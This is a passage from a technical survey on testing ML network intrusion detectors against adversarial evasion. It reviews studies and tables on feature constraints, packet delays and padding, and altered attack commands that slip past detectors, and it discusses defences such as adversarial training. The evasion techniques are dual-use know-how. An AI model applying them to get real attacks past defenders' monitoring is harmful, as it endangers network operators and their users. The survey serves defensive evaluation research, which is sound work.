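### Features that have to agree

Suppose a flow carries 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds, a rate of 3,000 bytes per second. A search changes the duration to 4 seconds but leaves the byte count and rate unchanged. No exporter could produce that record, because 6,000 bytes in 4 seconds is 1,500 bytes per second. The tester can correct the rate, but the detector may then give the record a different score, possibly one that triggers the alert again.

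Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, sort the rules for a feasible vector into four types. The examples here are illustrations:

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Which features can change | The attacker can't directly edit the size of the server's replies |
| Which values are possible | A packet count is a whole number and never negative |
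| How features depend on each other | Rate equals bytes divided by duration |
| Whether the overall distribution survives | The altered flows still have realistic combinations of size and timing |

They found that these rules significantly affected the success of white-box attacks. A tester can enforce such rules by discarding vectors that break them or by repairing the vectors during the search. Ntako Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025), in *CPAD*, repair the vectors. Their method changes the most influential features it is allowed to change, then moves the result back to the nearest region that satisfies the rules. It still evaded a deep model with password-guessing, botnet and denial-of-service attacks.

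Even a feature vector whose values are all consistent may not correspond to any sequence of packets that carries out the attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) therefore calls its test a feature-space stress test, although it recalculates dependent features. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) placed no protocol limits on its changes and likewise describes its results as a "model-space vulnerability".

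### How often tests break the rules

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) ran seven standard search methods on attacks from NSL-KDD and filtered the altered feature vectors. The filter checks that yes-or-no features are 0 or 1, that each flow has exactly one protocol, and that the service and connection status suit that protocol. For the worst method, 80.3% of the altered vectors failed these checks.

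They then tried vectors designed on a neural network against other models, before and after filtering. The paper doesn't define its "severity" score, which appears to be the percentage of altered attacks that escape:

| Target | PGD, before | PGD, after | Carlini-Wagner, before | Carlini-Wagner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 48.0 | 4.3 | 39.2 | 31.4 |
| Decision tree | 38.0 | 2.4 | 32.8 | 23.3 |
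| Convolutional network | 54.4 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

PGD changes nearly every feature, so it often breaks one of the filter's rules. The Carlini-Wagner method looks for the smallest change that evades detection, and the random forest remained vulnerable to it after filtering. Filtering thus removes much of the apparent danger but not all of it. The published filter would reject valid attacks that use protocols other than TCP, and it could accept invalid ones because it doesn't check whether durations and byte counts are consistent.

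Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, looked at exactly that kind of agreement. They attacked a neural network trained on UNSW-NB15, using 4,788 denial-of-service flows that it had detected. They let the search change 24 timing features, 25 volume features or both, and then applied eight checks, such as whether the mean packet length lies between the shortest and the longest. Every original flow passed. At the largest budget, a tenth of each feature's range in the training data, the results were:

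| Features changed | Method | Attack success rate | Successful evasions that fail a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 2.0% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | over 99.9% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 99.8% |

An attack's success rate is a poor guide to whether its evasions are valid. Two FGSM runs had success rates near 61%, but 2% of the successful evasions failed a validity check when the search changed only timing, compared with 98.5% when it also changed volume. Espindola and colleagues also altered timing and length in the packets themselves and recomputed the features, and none of the resulting records failed.

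The very high failure rates result partly from the audit's design. Three of the eight checks compare two fields that store the same byte count, with almost no tolerance, so any search that changes the two fields separately will fail these checks. The failures prove that the altered records are impossible, but they don't show that a search which kept the fields equal would have evaded the detector less often.

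Changing an attack's feature values may also make its original label wrong. If a search alters a flood's values until they describe only a few packets, "benign" may be a reasonable classification. Catillo, Pecchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Critique on the (Mis)Use of Feature-Space Attacks*, applied two popular methods to normal and denial-of-service traffic and suggest that many apparent failures come from this kind of distortion, not from weaknesses in the model. They call their results an initial warning and advise extreme caution in drawing lessons about defences from such tests.

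### A worked evaluation

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) deals with several of these problems. Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as substitutes for "zero-day" attacks, which are new attacks that the detector has never seen. As a sanity check, Zaro also included some attacks that the detectors had not seen. The detectors performed very differently on these than on the altered attacks, and that difference became the subject of the paper.

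Zaro started with the version of CIC-IDS2017 corrected by Liu's team, counted failed attacks as benign, and removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which left 82 features. Zaro then deleted 384,746 exact duplicates and 28 flows that had identical features but contradictory labels. About 1.7 million flows remained, including only 7,695 port scans and 104 web attacks.

Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network and an FT-Transformer on this data. The FT-Transformer relates features to each other using the attention mechanism found in language models. Zaro set each model's threshold so that 1% of a separate set of benign flows triggered an alert, and ran the whole experiment five times with different random samples. Without evasion, all four models detected at least 99.9% of the attack flows. Because the data was split randomly, these detection rates are an upper bound on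 performance in the field.

The simulated attacker could change 42 features. These cover the number, size and timing of the packets it sends, the flow's duration, and totals and rates for the whole flow. The other 40 features stayed fixed, including those for the server's replies, the TCP flags and the initial window sizes. Some of the changeable totals depend partly on the server, so the test gives the attacker slightly too much control.

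Zaro took logarithms before rescaling the features, so a budget limits the factor by which a value can grow or shrink. For the median changeable feature, the budgets work out as follows:

| Budget | Largest factor | Range for a value of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 850 to 1,180 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 530 to 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 200 to 5,000 |

Zaro considers changes up to 0.2 plausible for an attacker who controls their sending rate and packet sizes, and treats 0.5 as a stress test. The searches included FGSM and PGD transferred from a surrogate model, PGD run directly on the two neural networks, and SimBA on all four models. For the tree ensembles, Zaro added a search that tries values on either side of each split.

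To test unfamiliar attacks, Zaro removed one attack family from the training data, retrained the models and measured how many flows of that family they caught, then repeated this for each of the six families. The detection rates were:

| Model | Lowest under evasion, budget up to 0.2 | Lowest under evasion, budget 0.5 | Held-out families, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
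| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

Within the smaller budgets, every model caught at least 90.9% of the altered attacks, but the same kinds of model missed between 24% and 77% of flows from attack families they hadn't seen. An altered flow stays close to the attack it came from, whereas a new family may look quite different. The evasion score also doesn't reliably rank the models by how well they detect new families. The random forest and XGBoost were equally hard to evade, but the forest caught almost twice as many flows from new families.

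The averages also hide large differences between families:

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
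| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

The last two rows are based on only 221 and 32 test flows per run. Some results also varied widely with the random sample. The forest caught more than 80% of unfamiliar port-scan flows in two runs and about a quarter in the other three, so a single run is not enough to judge how well it detects them.

An attack can be noticed even when the detection rate is low. XGBoost flagged about 220 of the 2,309 port-scan flows, and a few alerts might be enough to reveal a scan if an analyst can find them among the false alarms. The AUROC for the same flows was 0.949, which would have hidden how few of them XGBoost flagged.

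Detectors designed to flag unfamiliar traffic did not solve the problem. An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic caught 4.6% of the attack flows on average at the same alert budget, and an isolation forest, which flags flows that are easy to separate from the rest, caught 10.5%. Zaro also tried flagging flows that the tree models classified as benign with low confidence. This caught an average of 67.0% of the attack flows with the random forest and 52.7% with XGBoost.

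### How well Zaro's results hold up

High detection under evasion might only mean that the search for evasions was weak. To rule this out for the tree ensembles, Zaro ran the exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues on up to 200 flows per family in each run. At a budget of 0.2, the solver proved that no evasion existed for at least 99.8% of the random forest's flows and, after rounding, 100% of XGBoost's. At 0.5, the figures were 98.8% and 99.3%. Over all runs, it found 55 working evasions and left 49 cases undecided. A better search could therefore find few additional evasions for the tested flows under the same permitted changes, but there is no such guarantee for the neural networks.

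The trees did better than Zaro had expected, possibly because many of their splits use features that the attacker wasn't allowed to change. The study did not test this explanation.

The altered flows also had inconsistent feature values. Zaro checked eight relationships between features, such as the one between bytes, duration and rate, and found that they failed on average in 74% to 93% of altered flows, depending on the method and budget. Zaro then repeated most of the searches, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The lowest detection rates for budgets up to 0.2 barely changed for the trees, rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the convolutional network, and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the FT-Transformer.

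Most of Zaro's altered vectors were impossible, but repairing them left the attacks about as effective as before. A filter like Grini's discards an invalid vector even when a small correction would make it valid, so it can understate what a more careful attacker could do. A high share of invalid vectors is a good reason to repeat the test with repaired vectors, but it doesn't mean the original success rate was too high.

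Zaro also trained on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and tested on the rest, then repeated the random-split experiment on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018. These runs left out the FT-Transformer:

| Test | Measure | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, split by time | Lowest under evasion | 98.5% | 98.2% | 80.3% |
| | Held-out families | 69.6% | 37.2% | 18.2% |
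| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Lowest under evasion | 99.8% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| | Held-out families | 83.3% | 71.0% | 28.5% |

The gap appears on both datasets, but for XGBoost it was about 60 points on the first and 28 on the second. The time split also raised the false-positive rate from the intended 1% to about 1.5%, so a threshold set on earlier traffic was already slightly out of date. The two datasets have very similar origins, so this is a fairly narrow test of whether the finding is general.

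### A study with the opposite result

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about random forests. It uses ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices, and asks each model to assign one of 12 labels, benign or a particular attack. The LSTM in the table is a neural network designed for sequences. Accuracy was:

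| Model | No attack | FGSM, budget 0.01 | FGSM, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 49.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |

The paper calls this the "False Champion Problem", an inverse relation between accuracy on ordinary traffic and resistance to evasion. Three models are too few to establish such a relation. Their order is fully reversed only at the smallest budget, and at 0.1 the LSTM is slightly ahead of the "CNN". In Zaro's study, the random forest did best on ordinary traffic and was also among the hardest to evade. The paper also recommends convolutional networks, but its "CNN" consists of six fully connected layers and has no convolutional ones.

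Losses also varied by type of attack, from 0.04% of the F1 score for password guessing to 78% for reconnaissance, which includes port scans. The paper links this variation to a "CLEVER" score, which it calculates as the average distance between flows of the same class. A CLEVER score normally estimates the smallest change that would fool a model. The paper's version doesn't involve the model, so it can't show how close the flows are to being misclassified.

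### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every choice that affects an evasion score:

| Choice | Zaro | *Categorical Robustness Assessment* |
|---|---|---|
| Changeable features | 42 of 82 | All 30, including flow ID, ports and timestamp |
| Scaling | Logarithm, then standard deviations | Standard deviations |
| Attack on the forest | Queries and exact search, as well as transfer | Transfer from the "CNN" |
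| Flows altered | Attacks only | Attacks and benign flows |
| Measure | Share of attack flows flagged at 1% false positives | Share of flows given the right one of 12 labels |

The changeable features are probably the most important difference. Timestamps can reveal staged attacks, as in the CADE experiment. If the flows' start times had a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 would let the search move each flow by about 14 minutes, possibly into the period of another attack. An attacker can choose when to strike, but this change would exploit a quirk of the dataset and reveal little about the traffic. Rajhans and Khawarey's results fit this explanation, because their forest's performance also collapsed on UNSW-NB15 when Square Attack could change every feature.

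The budgets are hard to compare because they use different scales. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* describes 0.01 as 1% of the normalised range, but after the paper's rescaling it is 1% of a standard deviation. A few very large transfers can inflate the standard deviation of a byte count. If it were a million bytes, a budget of 0.01 would allow a change of 10,000 bytes, more than four times what the client sent in the password-guessing example. Zaro avoids this by using logarithms, which make the limit depend on the size of the original value.

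The measures also count different things. When a model labels a port scan as an operating-system scan, its 12-class accuracy falls, but the operator still gets an alert. Altered benign flows also lower accuracy without helping any attack escape. The drop to 26.8% therefore doesn't mean 73% of attacks escaped.

These differences may not fully explain the results. The forest did far worse than the "CNN" at the smallest budget, although the changes were designed to fool the "CNN", and a tenfold larger budget made almost no further difference. A mistake in rescaling the altered flows before passing them to the forest could produce the same pattern. Running unaltered flows through the same code would test for this mistake.

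No experiment has changed these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. For an attacker limited to the 42 features, Zaro's evidence about tree ensembles is much stronger, because it includes direct attacks on the trees and an exact search. But it doesn't show that trees are safe when an attacker controls more features, for example by running both ends of a botnet connection.

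Evasion tests don't settle which kind of model to choose. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that was given each flow as text. The two tied on ordinary tests within one dataset. XGBoost's F1 was 15 points higher on another network, while RoBERTa's was about 17 points higher under evasion at a medium budget. The comparison isn't quite equal, because only RoBERTa's input included the feature names.

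A tester can run the same search twice, first changing only the features that the expected attacker controls and then allowing changes to any feature. If a detector passes the first test but fails the second, its resistance depends on the features held fixed in the first. The tester then needs to find out whether an attacker could change those features indirectly, for instance by sending requests that make the server reply differently.

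## Testing evasion by changing real traffic

A feature vector that fools a model and passes every consistency check still may not correspond to any working attack. Testers can check evasion more directly by making changes at the traffic or host level. These tests take more work and cover fewer attacks, and some are much closer than others to what an attacker could do.

### Why features don't convert back into packets

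*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem for any detector that computes features from a real object, such as a program or a network flow. A function φ turns the object z into a feature vector x. For an intrusion detector, φ is the flow exporter plus any rescaling. An image classifier's features are the pixels of the image, so anyone who can change a feature can change the picture. A flow exporter, by contrast, discards most of its input, so many packet sequences give the same flow record. Some records match no packet sequence at all. φ also has no usable gradient, so a search can find that a larger mean packet size would lower the score, but not which packet to change.

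Suppose the password guesser from the earlier example pads some packets to raise that mean. The byte count rises too, the server may send extra acknowledgements, and the flow may last longer. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. If the attacker wants the change δ and alters the traffic by T, the detector receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η stands for the side effects. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance, and it may push the score either way. The exception is when x + δ already has the lowest score that the feature rules allow, because η can't then lower it further.

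Pierazzi and colleagues ask researchers to state four constraints on any such attack. The examples here apply them to network traffic:

| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Which changes are available | The attacker can delay their own packets but not the server's |
| What the attack must still do | The guesses still reach the login service |
| Whether the result looks plausible | An analyst who inspects the traffic sees nothing odd |
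| Whether it survives preprocessing | A firewall that drops malformed packets doesn't undo the change |

No general method can prove that an altered program still does the same thing, so this constraint is defined through tests. For traffic, the equivalent test is to run the altered attack and check whether it still works.

They also prove that a real-world evasion can exist only if a feature-space evasion exists under the same rules. If an exact search finds no permitted feature vector that evades the detector, no traffic within those limits can evade it either. Finding such a vector guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change.

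Their own experiment was on Android malware. Using about 170,000 apps, they built working malicious apps that evaded a well-known detector, on average within minutes. This shows that attackers can sometimes overcome the problem for software, but not how hard that is for network traffic.

### Editing a recording or making new traffic

A tester can change traffic in several ways, which differ in cost, realism and repeatability:

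| Method | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit recorded packets | Low, but needs the original packets | The server and the network don't react to the change | Exact |
| Generate packets from a model of the traffic | Low per flow once the generator exists | Depends on the model, and the packets may not attack anything | High |
| Replay edited packets on a test network | Moderate | Includes real delays and losses, but much of the exchange is scripted | Good, with small variations |
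| Run the altered attack from a machine | High: machines, permission, recording and labelling | Highest for the network tested | Varies, so needs several runs |

Verkerken and colleagues explain that an edited recording can mislead because it omits the effects the edits would have on a real network. Larger packets use more bandwidth, which may delay or reorder other traffic, and a change of speed may cause losses and retransmissions. An attacker could replay the edited file from their own machine, although this normally requires administrator rights. In that case, the researchers argue, the tester should give the detector the traffic that the router records, not the edited file.

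When testers run the real attack, outsiders can seldom repeat the test on the same network. A virtual network or traffic simulator makes the test easier to repeat, but the testers then have to show that the simulated machines behave like the originals.

### Two studies that edited packets

Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran an early and influential packet-level test in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. Their attacker gets no feedback from the detector and trains a surrogate model instead. A generative network then generates feature vectors that the surrogate classifies with low confidence. Finally, a search tries different delays and extra packets, within limits on added time and traffic, to bring the altered attack's features as close as possible to the generated ones.

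The main target was Kitsune, the detector built from autoencoders. The table shows how much of the attack traffic that Kitsune had originally detected escaped after the changes, depending on how many of its features the attacker knew:

| Attack | All features known | Half known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai botnet | 99.4% | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending unexpected inputs) | 98.7% | 98.6% | 82.7% |
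| Port scan | 97.7% | 72.7% | 35.6% |
| Denial of service | 78.5% | 68.8% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 41.2% | 33.1% |

The often-quoted result of over 97% applies to half of the attacks and to an attacker who can reproduce the whole feature extractor. Han and colleagues defend this assumption because researchers often publish their features. Kitsune's features are published, but this is less true of commercial products.

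They prefer to measure the fall in the detector's anomaly score, because the evasion rate depends on the threshold. For distributed denial of service, the score fell by more than 99.99%, but Kitsune still caught 44% of the traffic because the original scores were far above the threshold. The evasion rate is more informative here, since an operator sees only whether there is an alert.

Kitsune was also unusually easy to evade. When the attacker had full knowledge of the features, between 34% and 60% of the same botnet traffic escaped five other models that used Kitsune's features. When Kitsune's own model used flow features instead, 39% escaped.

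Han and colleagues replayed the altered attacks on virtual machines and checked that they still worked. The botnet's scan, for example, still found the same eight devices. Denial-of-service floods lost some bandwidth and other attacks slowed down, but within the budget. This is a much stronger check than most feature-space studies make. However, Han and colleagues describe the attack as offline, and the evasion rates come from edited recordings, so the replays show that the attacks worked but not that the replayed traffic would have evaded the detector.

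*Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations* (Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, 2026) applies packet editing to Modbus TCP, a simple protocol that control stations use to read and command industrial devices, such as those in an electrical substation. The protocol has no authentication or encryption. Stations poll devices on a fixed schedule, so normal traffic is very regular.

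Galli and colleagues used recordings from a simulated substation, with the attacker on an outside machine, an operator's station or a field device. For each position they trained a decision tree, a random forest and a boosted model. They then delayed the attacker's packets, padded them or did both, and recomputed the flows. The table gives the range of detection rates across the three models:

| Change | Outside machine | Operator's station | Field device |
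|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9–100% | 78–84% | 91–95% |
| Random delays | 99.8–100% | 21–29% | 16–26% |
| Longest delays | 99.6–99.9% | 18–27% | 0–2% |
| Padding on half the packets | 37–52% | 36–70% | 36–41% |
| Padding on all packets | 0–34% | 42–79% | 0–11% |
| Longest delays and padding on all | 0–25% | 20–82% | 27–62% |

Detection fell below 50% in 31 of the 45 combinations of position, model and change. But detection from the operator's station was mediocre even without changes. Delays from the outside machine had almost no effect, and Galli and colleagues suggest this is because traffic between networks already varies in timing. The models may also have relied mainly on packet sizes in that position, since padding worked well there.

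Combining the changes often reduced detection less than one change alone. On the field device, the longest delays reduced detection to almost zero, but adding padding raised it to between 27% and 62%. As a side effect, the second change may have moved the flow back to the malicious side of the model's decision boundary. This is more likely than the explanation Galli and colleagues suggest for a similar result at the operator's station, that the combined changes resemble legitimate variation, because that resemblance should make the traffic harder to detect.

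The test also gives the attacker some unrealistic help, because it calculates each delay from the recorded time of the next packet. A real attacker could only predict that time, although regular polling would make that easier. The altered messages had to follow the protocol's format and keep their order, but this doesn't prove that a real device would still act on them.

### Generating packets from a specification

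Flood started with a feature vector and built packets to match, the reverse of what most packet editors do. To find that vector, the method uses a formal specification, a precise statement such as "the model must still classify this flow as an attack if its packet sizes vary within these limits". A verification program then tries to prove the statement. If it fails, it returns a counterexample, a permitted vector that the model classifies as benign.

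A second program, PackGen, turns the counterexample into packets. It reads a recording of the original attack and summarises it as a Markov chain, a set of packet types with the probability that each follows another. It then adjusts the sizes and timings in the chain to match the counterexample and writes a new packet recording. PackGen can produce several thousand packets per second, whereas rerunning a slow attack would take the attack's full duration each time.

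Flood first checked whether PackGen could imitate unaltered traffic from a denial-of-service attack. The client sent an average of 5.99 packets per flow in about 4,000 recorded flows and 6.01 in the generated flows. Other size measurements also matched closely, but flow durations differed by about 0.3 seconds.

The evasion test used small neural networks and three attackers. One could change packet sizes, one could change timing, and one could change both. The search found an evasion for every flow against an ordinary network, and for 83.5% to 85.5% of flows against one that Flood had trained to resist such changes. The thesis labels these figures "adversarial accuracy", which normally means the share the detector gets right, but its discussion makes sense only if they are attack success rates. PackGen could reproduce all three kinds of evasion as packets.

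Verification did slightly better than PGD, the standard gradient search, in one case, finding timing changes that fooled the resistant network for 85.5% of flows instead of 84.0%. It also covers every vector the specification allows, which PGD doesn't. But it is slow and doesn't scale to very large networks. In a related experiment on SQL injection, the analysis took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop. In that experiment, delays were the most effective change, and padding needed much larger limits. The reverse was true on Modbus traffic from the outside machine, so neither is the stronger test in general.

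PackGen's main weakness is that it copies an attack's traffic pattern but not necessarily its effect. It can fill packets with random content, which may be enough to test a detector that ignores payloads but wouldn't exploit a vulnerable server. PackGen also works best when the recorded flows are similar and the features correspond directly to individual packets. Its output is best treated as candidates to test with a real attack.

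### Changing the attack itself

An attacker who makes a host-level change doesn't need to design packets. Verkerken and colleagues call this a host-space perturbation and define it as a different set of actions on the same machines that achieves the same goal, without giving the attacker extra machines or privileges. The change doesn't have to be small in feature space or evade detection.

Verkerken and colleagues collected 316 papers linked to six well-known works on the subject to see whether anyone had tested this. A keyword search reduced these to 201, which two researchers examined. Nearly all had altered previously collected data. Only 12 of the 201 had gathered their own traffic from a real network, and none had varied the attacker's commands. The closest was a 2024 study by Catillo and others, which slowed traffic by changing the attacking machine's network settings. That requires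 administrator rights and also slows the machine's harmless traffic to the same target. Verkerken and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may have missed relevant papers.

In their main experiment, an attacker tries to guess passwords on a remote-login server. The attacker controls one machine inside the network, without administrator rights, and changes a single character in the command that starts the guessing tool. The goal is the same, but the tool now opens a new connection for each guess instead of making several per connection.

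They trained five kinds of model on the corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contain only the original form of the attack. They produced the altered form in a simulator, on machines configured to match those in the datasets. The detection rates were:

| Model | Original attack | Altered, 2017 data | Altered, 2017 data with all attack types in training | Altered, 2018 data |
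|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | over 99% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Random forest | over 99% | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | over 99% | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | over 99% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Neural network | over 99% | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Gradient boosting was the one clear exception, but only when password guessing was the sole attack in its training data. Adding the other attacks from CIC-IDS2017 cut its detection rate from 98.6% to almost zero. Training on more kinds of attack therefore doesn't necessarily help a detector recognise a new form of one already in its training data.

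Some of the drop in detection may come from the simulator. Verkerken and colleagues also used the simulator to run the original command under different network conditions and on a newer operating system. Most models still detected between 73% and 99% of these flows, down from over 99%, but the random forest trained on the 2018 data detected none. Its failure to detect the altered command is therefore weak evidence that the alteration caused the failure. For the other models, altering the command reduced detection far more than these changes did, except for gradient boosting trained on the 2017 data.

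### The same change in a home network

A test in a real home network avoids that problem because both forms of the attack ran between the same two laptops. The network had more than 35 active devices, including computers, games consoles and smart light bulbs. Verkerken and colleagues recorded normal use and both forms of the attack, then trained one set of models on each form and tested it on the other. Every model detected the form it was trained on almost perfectly, with almost no false alarms.

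| Model | Trained on several guesses per connection, tested on one | Trained on one guess per connection, tested on several |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 49% | 100% |
| Neural network | 0% | 100% |

The neural network missed the altered attack completely in one direction and caught all of it in the other, so testing only one direction would have led to the wrong conclusion about the network. Training only requires a model to separate the known attack from benign traffic, so where the model draws the boundary beyond those examples is partly a matter of chance.

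Detecting only part of the attack could still reveal it, as with Zaro's port scans, so the 0% detection rates are far more worrying than the support vector machine's 49%.

The edit is small, but it changes the flows a lot. The paper is inconsistent about which form has the longer flows, but several guesses per connection should take longer than one. If so, flows with several guesses lasted about five times as long as flows with one, with 60% more packets from the client and 155% more from the server. Both the duration and the server's packet count changed by more than Zaro's smaller budgets typically allowed, so a detector could pass Zaro's test at those budgets and still miss this attack.

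### Other tools and attacks

Verkerken and colleagues tested the models trained on the benchmark datasets against two other password-guessing tools. The support vector machine and neural network caught at least 89% of the flows from one tool, while the three tree-based models caught at most about 2%. With the other tool, two of the ten combinations of model and dataset caught 66% and 88% of the flows, and the other eight caught a third or less. Changes that required more control over the machine, such as altering its network settings or replacing its operating system, were generally less effective than switching tools.

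They also tested three more complex detectors: an autoencoder, a recurrent network and a large language model that received example flows in its prompt. Each detected about 99% or more of the original password guessing and none of the altered version.

Results varied more for other attacks on CIC-IDS2017. Different versions of a slow denial-of-service attack evaded all five models. The models still detected altered port scans 57% to 71% of the time, partly because some closely resembled the scans in the training data. Detection of web fuzzing fell to 20% for the tree-based models and to zero for the other two, but the published rates suggest that the baseline test set contained only about 21 attack flows.

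On ACI-IoT-2023, an altered password-guessing attack escaped every model except the decision tree, which caught all of it. However, the researchers couldn't establish which commands the dataset's makers had used, so they couldn't be certain how their attack differed from the original. One adjustment to the original tool changed neither the flows nor the detection rate.

### Imitating the change in recorded data

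A researcher who has only the recorded flows might try to imitate the altered command by editing them. To test this approach, Verkerken and colleagues estimated that a connection with several guesses would have about six times as many packets as a connection with one. They scaled the packet and byte counts up or down by that factor and corrected the dependent features to keep each vector consistent. They then tested each imitation on models trained on the real form of the attack it imitated.

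If the imitations had been accurate, every model should have detected them. The support vector machine and the neural network did, but the decision tree, random forest and gradient boosting detected none. A tester who relied on the edited flows would have wrongly concluded that these three models miss the real attack, which they detect almost perfectly.

The estimate of six was far off because opening and closing a connection takes many packets, however many guesses it carries. Someone who knew the real differences could probably have made a better imitation. But Verkerken and colleagues point out that finding those differences requires running the attack, which would give the tester the real traffic and make an imitation unnecessary. They consider editing the recorded packets even less practical for this change, since it would mean inventing or deleting whole connections.

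### Evasion or failure to generalise?

These experiments arguably show an ordinary failure to generalise. The models were trained on one form of an attack and missed another, much as Zaro's models missed attack families held out of training. The researchers did not search for weaknesses in any particular model. Their analysis supports this view, because the two forms of password guessing fall into separate clusters when plotted by their features. When the researchers added examples of an altered attack to the training data, detection of that form rose above 99.9%.

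Verkerken and colleagues accept that the altered flows lie outside the training distribution, but argue that this doesn't matter to the attacker, who still gets past the detector and achieves the same goal. They add that research on malware and phishing already counts large, visible changes as evasion.

The reply is convincing for estimating an operator's risk. An evasion that takes one keystroke and no knowledge of the model is more worrying than one that needs gradients, and it avoids most of the practical obstacles discussed earlier. The attacker doesn't know which form the detector has learned, but loses little by trying another if an alert wouldn't end the attack.

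The objection matters more for explaining the failures. The training data contained so little variety that these results don't show that one type of model is inherently fragile. A commercial detector trained on many tools and settings might do much better, but nobody has run this test on one. These detection rates also aren't directly comparable with those from a gradient search, which looks for the smallest change that evades detection rather than another natural way to run the attack.

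A tester with a small budget can start by running each important attack with several tools and settings and comparing the resulting flows. Verkerken and colleagues recommend checking which changes affect the features, since variants that produce the same flows don't need separate tests. They also ask researchers to publish the exact commands they used to generate attack traffic. Without those commands, a reader can't tell whether "password guessing" in a results table covers many forms of the attack or only one.

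## Testing whether a defence works

The models that Verkerken and colleagues tested learned to catch an altered attack once it was in their training data, but an attacker could respond by altering the attack in a different way. A fair test of a defence therefore has to include adaptive attacks, which someone designs after the defence is in place and with knowledge of how it works.

| Defence | How it works | Main cost | Test it must pass |
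|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on altered attacks | Training time, often some accuracy on ordinary traffic | New attacks aimed at the retrained model, including methods not used in training |
| Ensemble | Combines the verdicts of several models | Computation | Attacks aimed at the combined verdict |
| Detection of altered inputs | A second model flags inputs that look manipulated | Its own false alarms | Attacks that try to evade both models at once |
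| Feature choice | Drops or hides features that attackers can easily change | Lost information | Attacks through the remaining features, and a test on another network |
| Verification or certification | Proves that the verdict is right or constant over a defined set of inputs | Computation, limits on the model, often some accuracy | A check that the set contains the traffic that matters |

Every comparison should also hold the false-positive rate fixed. A detector that flags more of everything will flag more altered attacks too.

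### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the evasion search into the training. With θ for the model's adjustable weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, it solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

where x′ must stay within the budget and the feature rules. The inner part looks for the permitted change that hurts the model most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. In the full procedure the two alternate, so each round of altered flows targets the latest version of the model.

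Many intrusion-detection papers use a simpler approach, in which they generate altered attacks once, add them to the training set and retrain. elShehaby and Matrawy did this on UNSW-NB15 with two attack methods that respect feature constraints, ZOO and Carlini-Wagner. Attack success fell from 19.8% to 0.8% for ZOO and from 59.7% to 3.9% for Carlini-Wagner. Generating the training examples took 40 to 44 minutes for each method. However, they tested each retrained model only against the method used to retrain it, and they say the protection applies mainly to the attacks used in training.

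Vitorino and colleagues consider adversarial training the most effective defence available, but warn that it often reduces performance on ordinary traffic. They also warn against training on unrealistic samples. A model that learns from impossible flows picks up distorted patterns, which can harm its performance on real traffic and amount to accidental poisoning.

### Eight attacks, fifteen models and three defences

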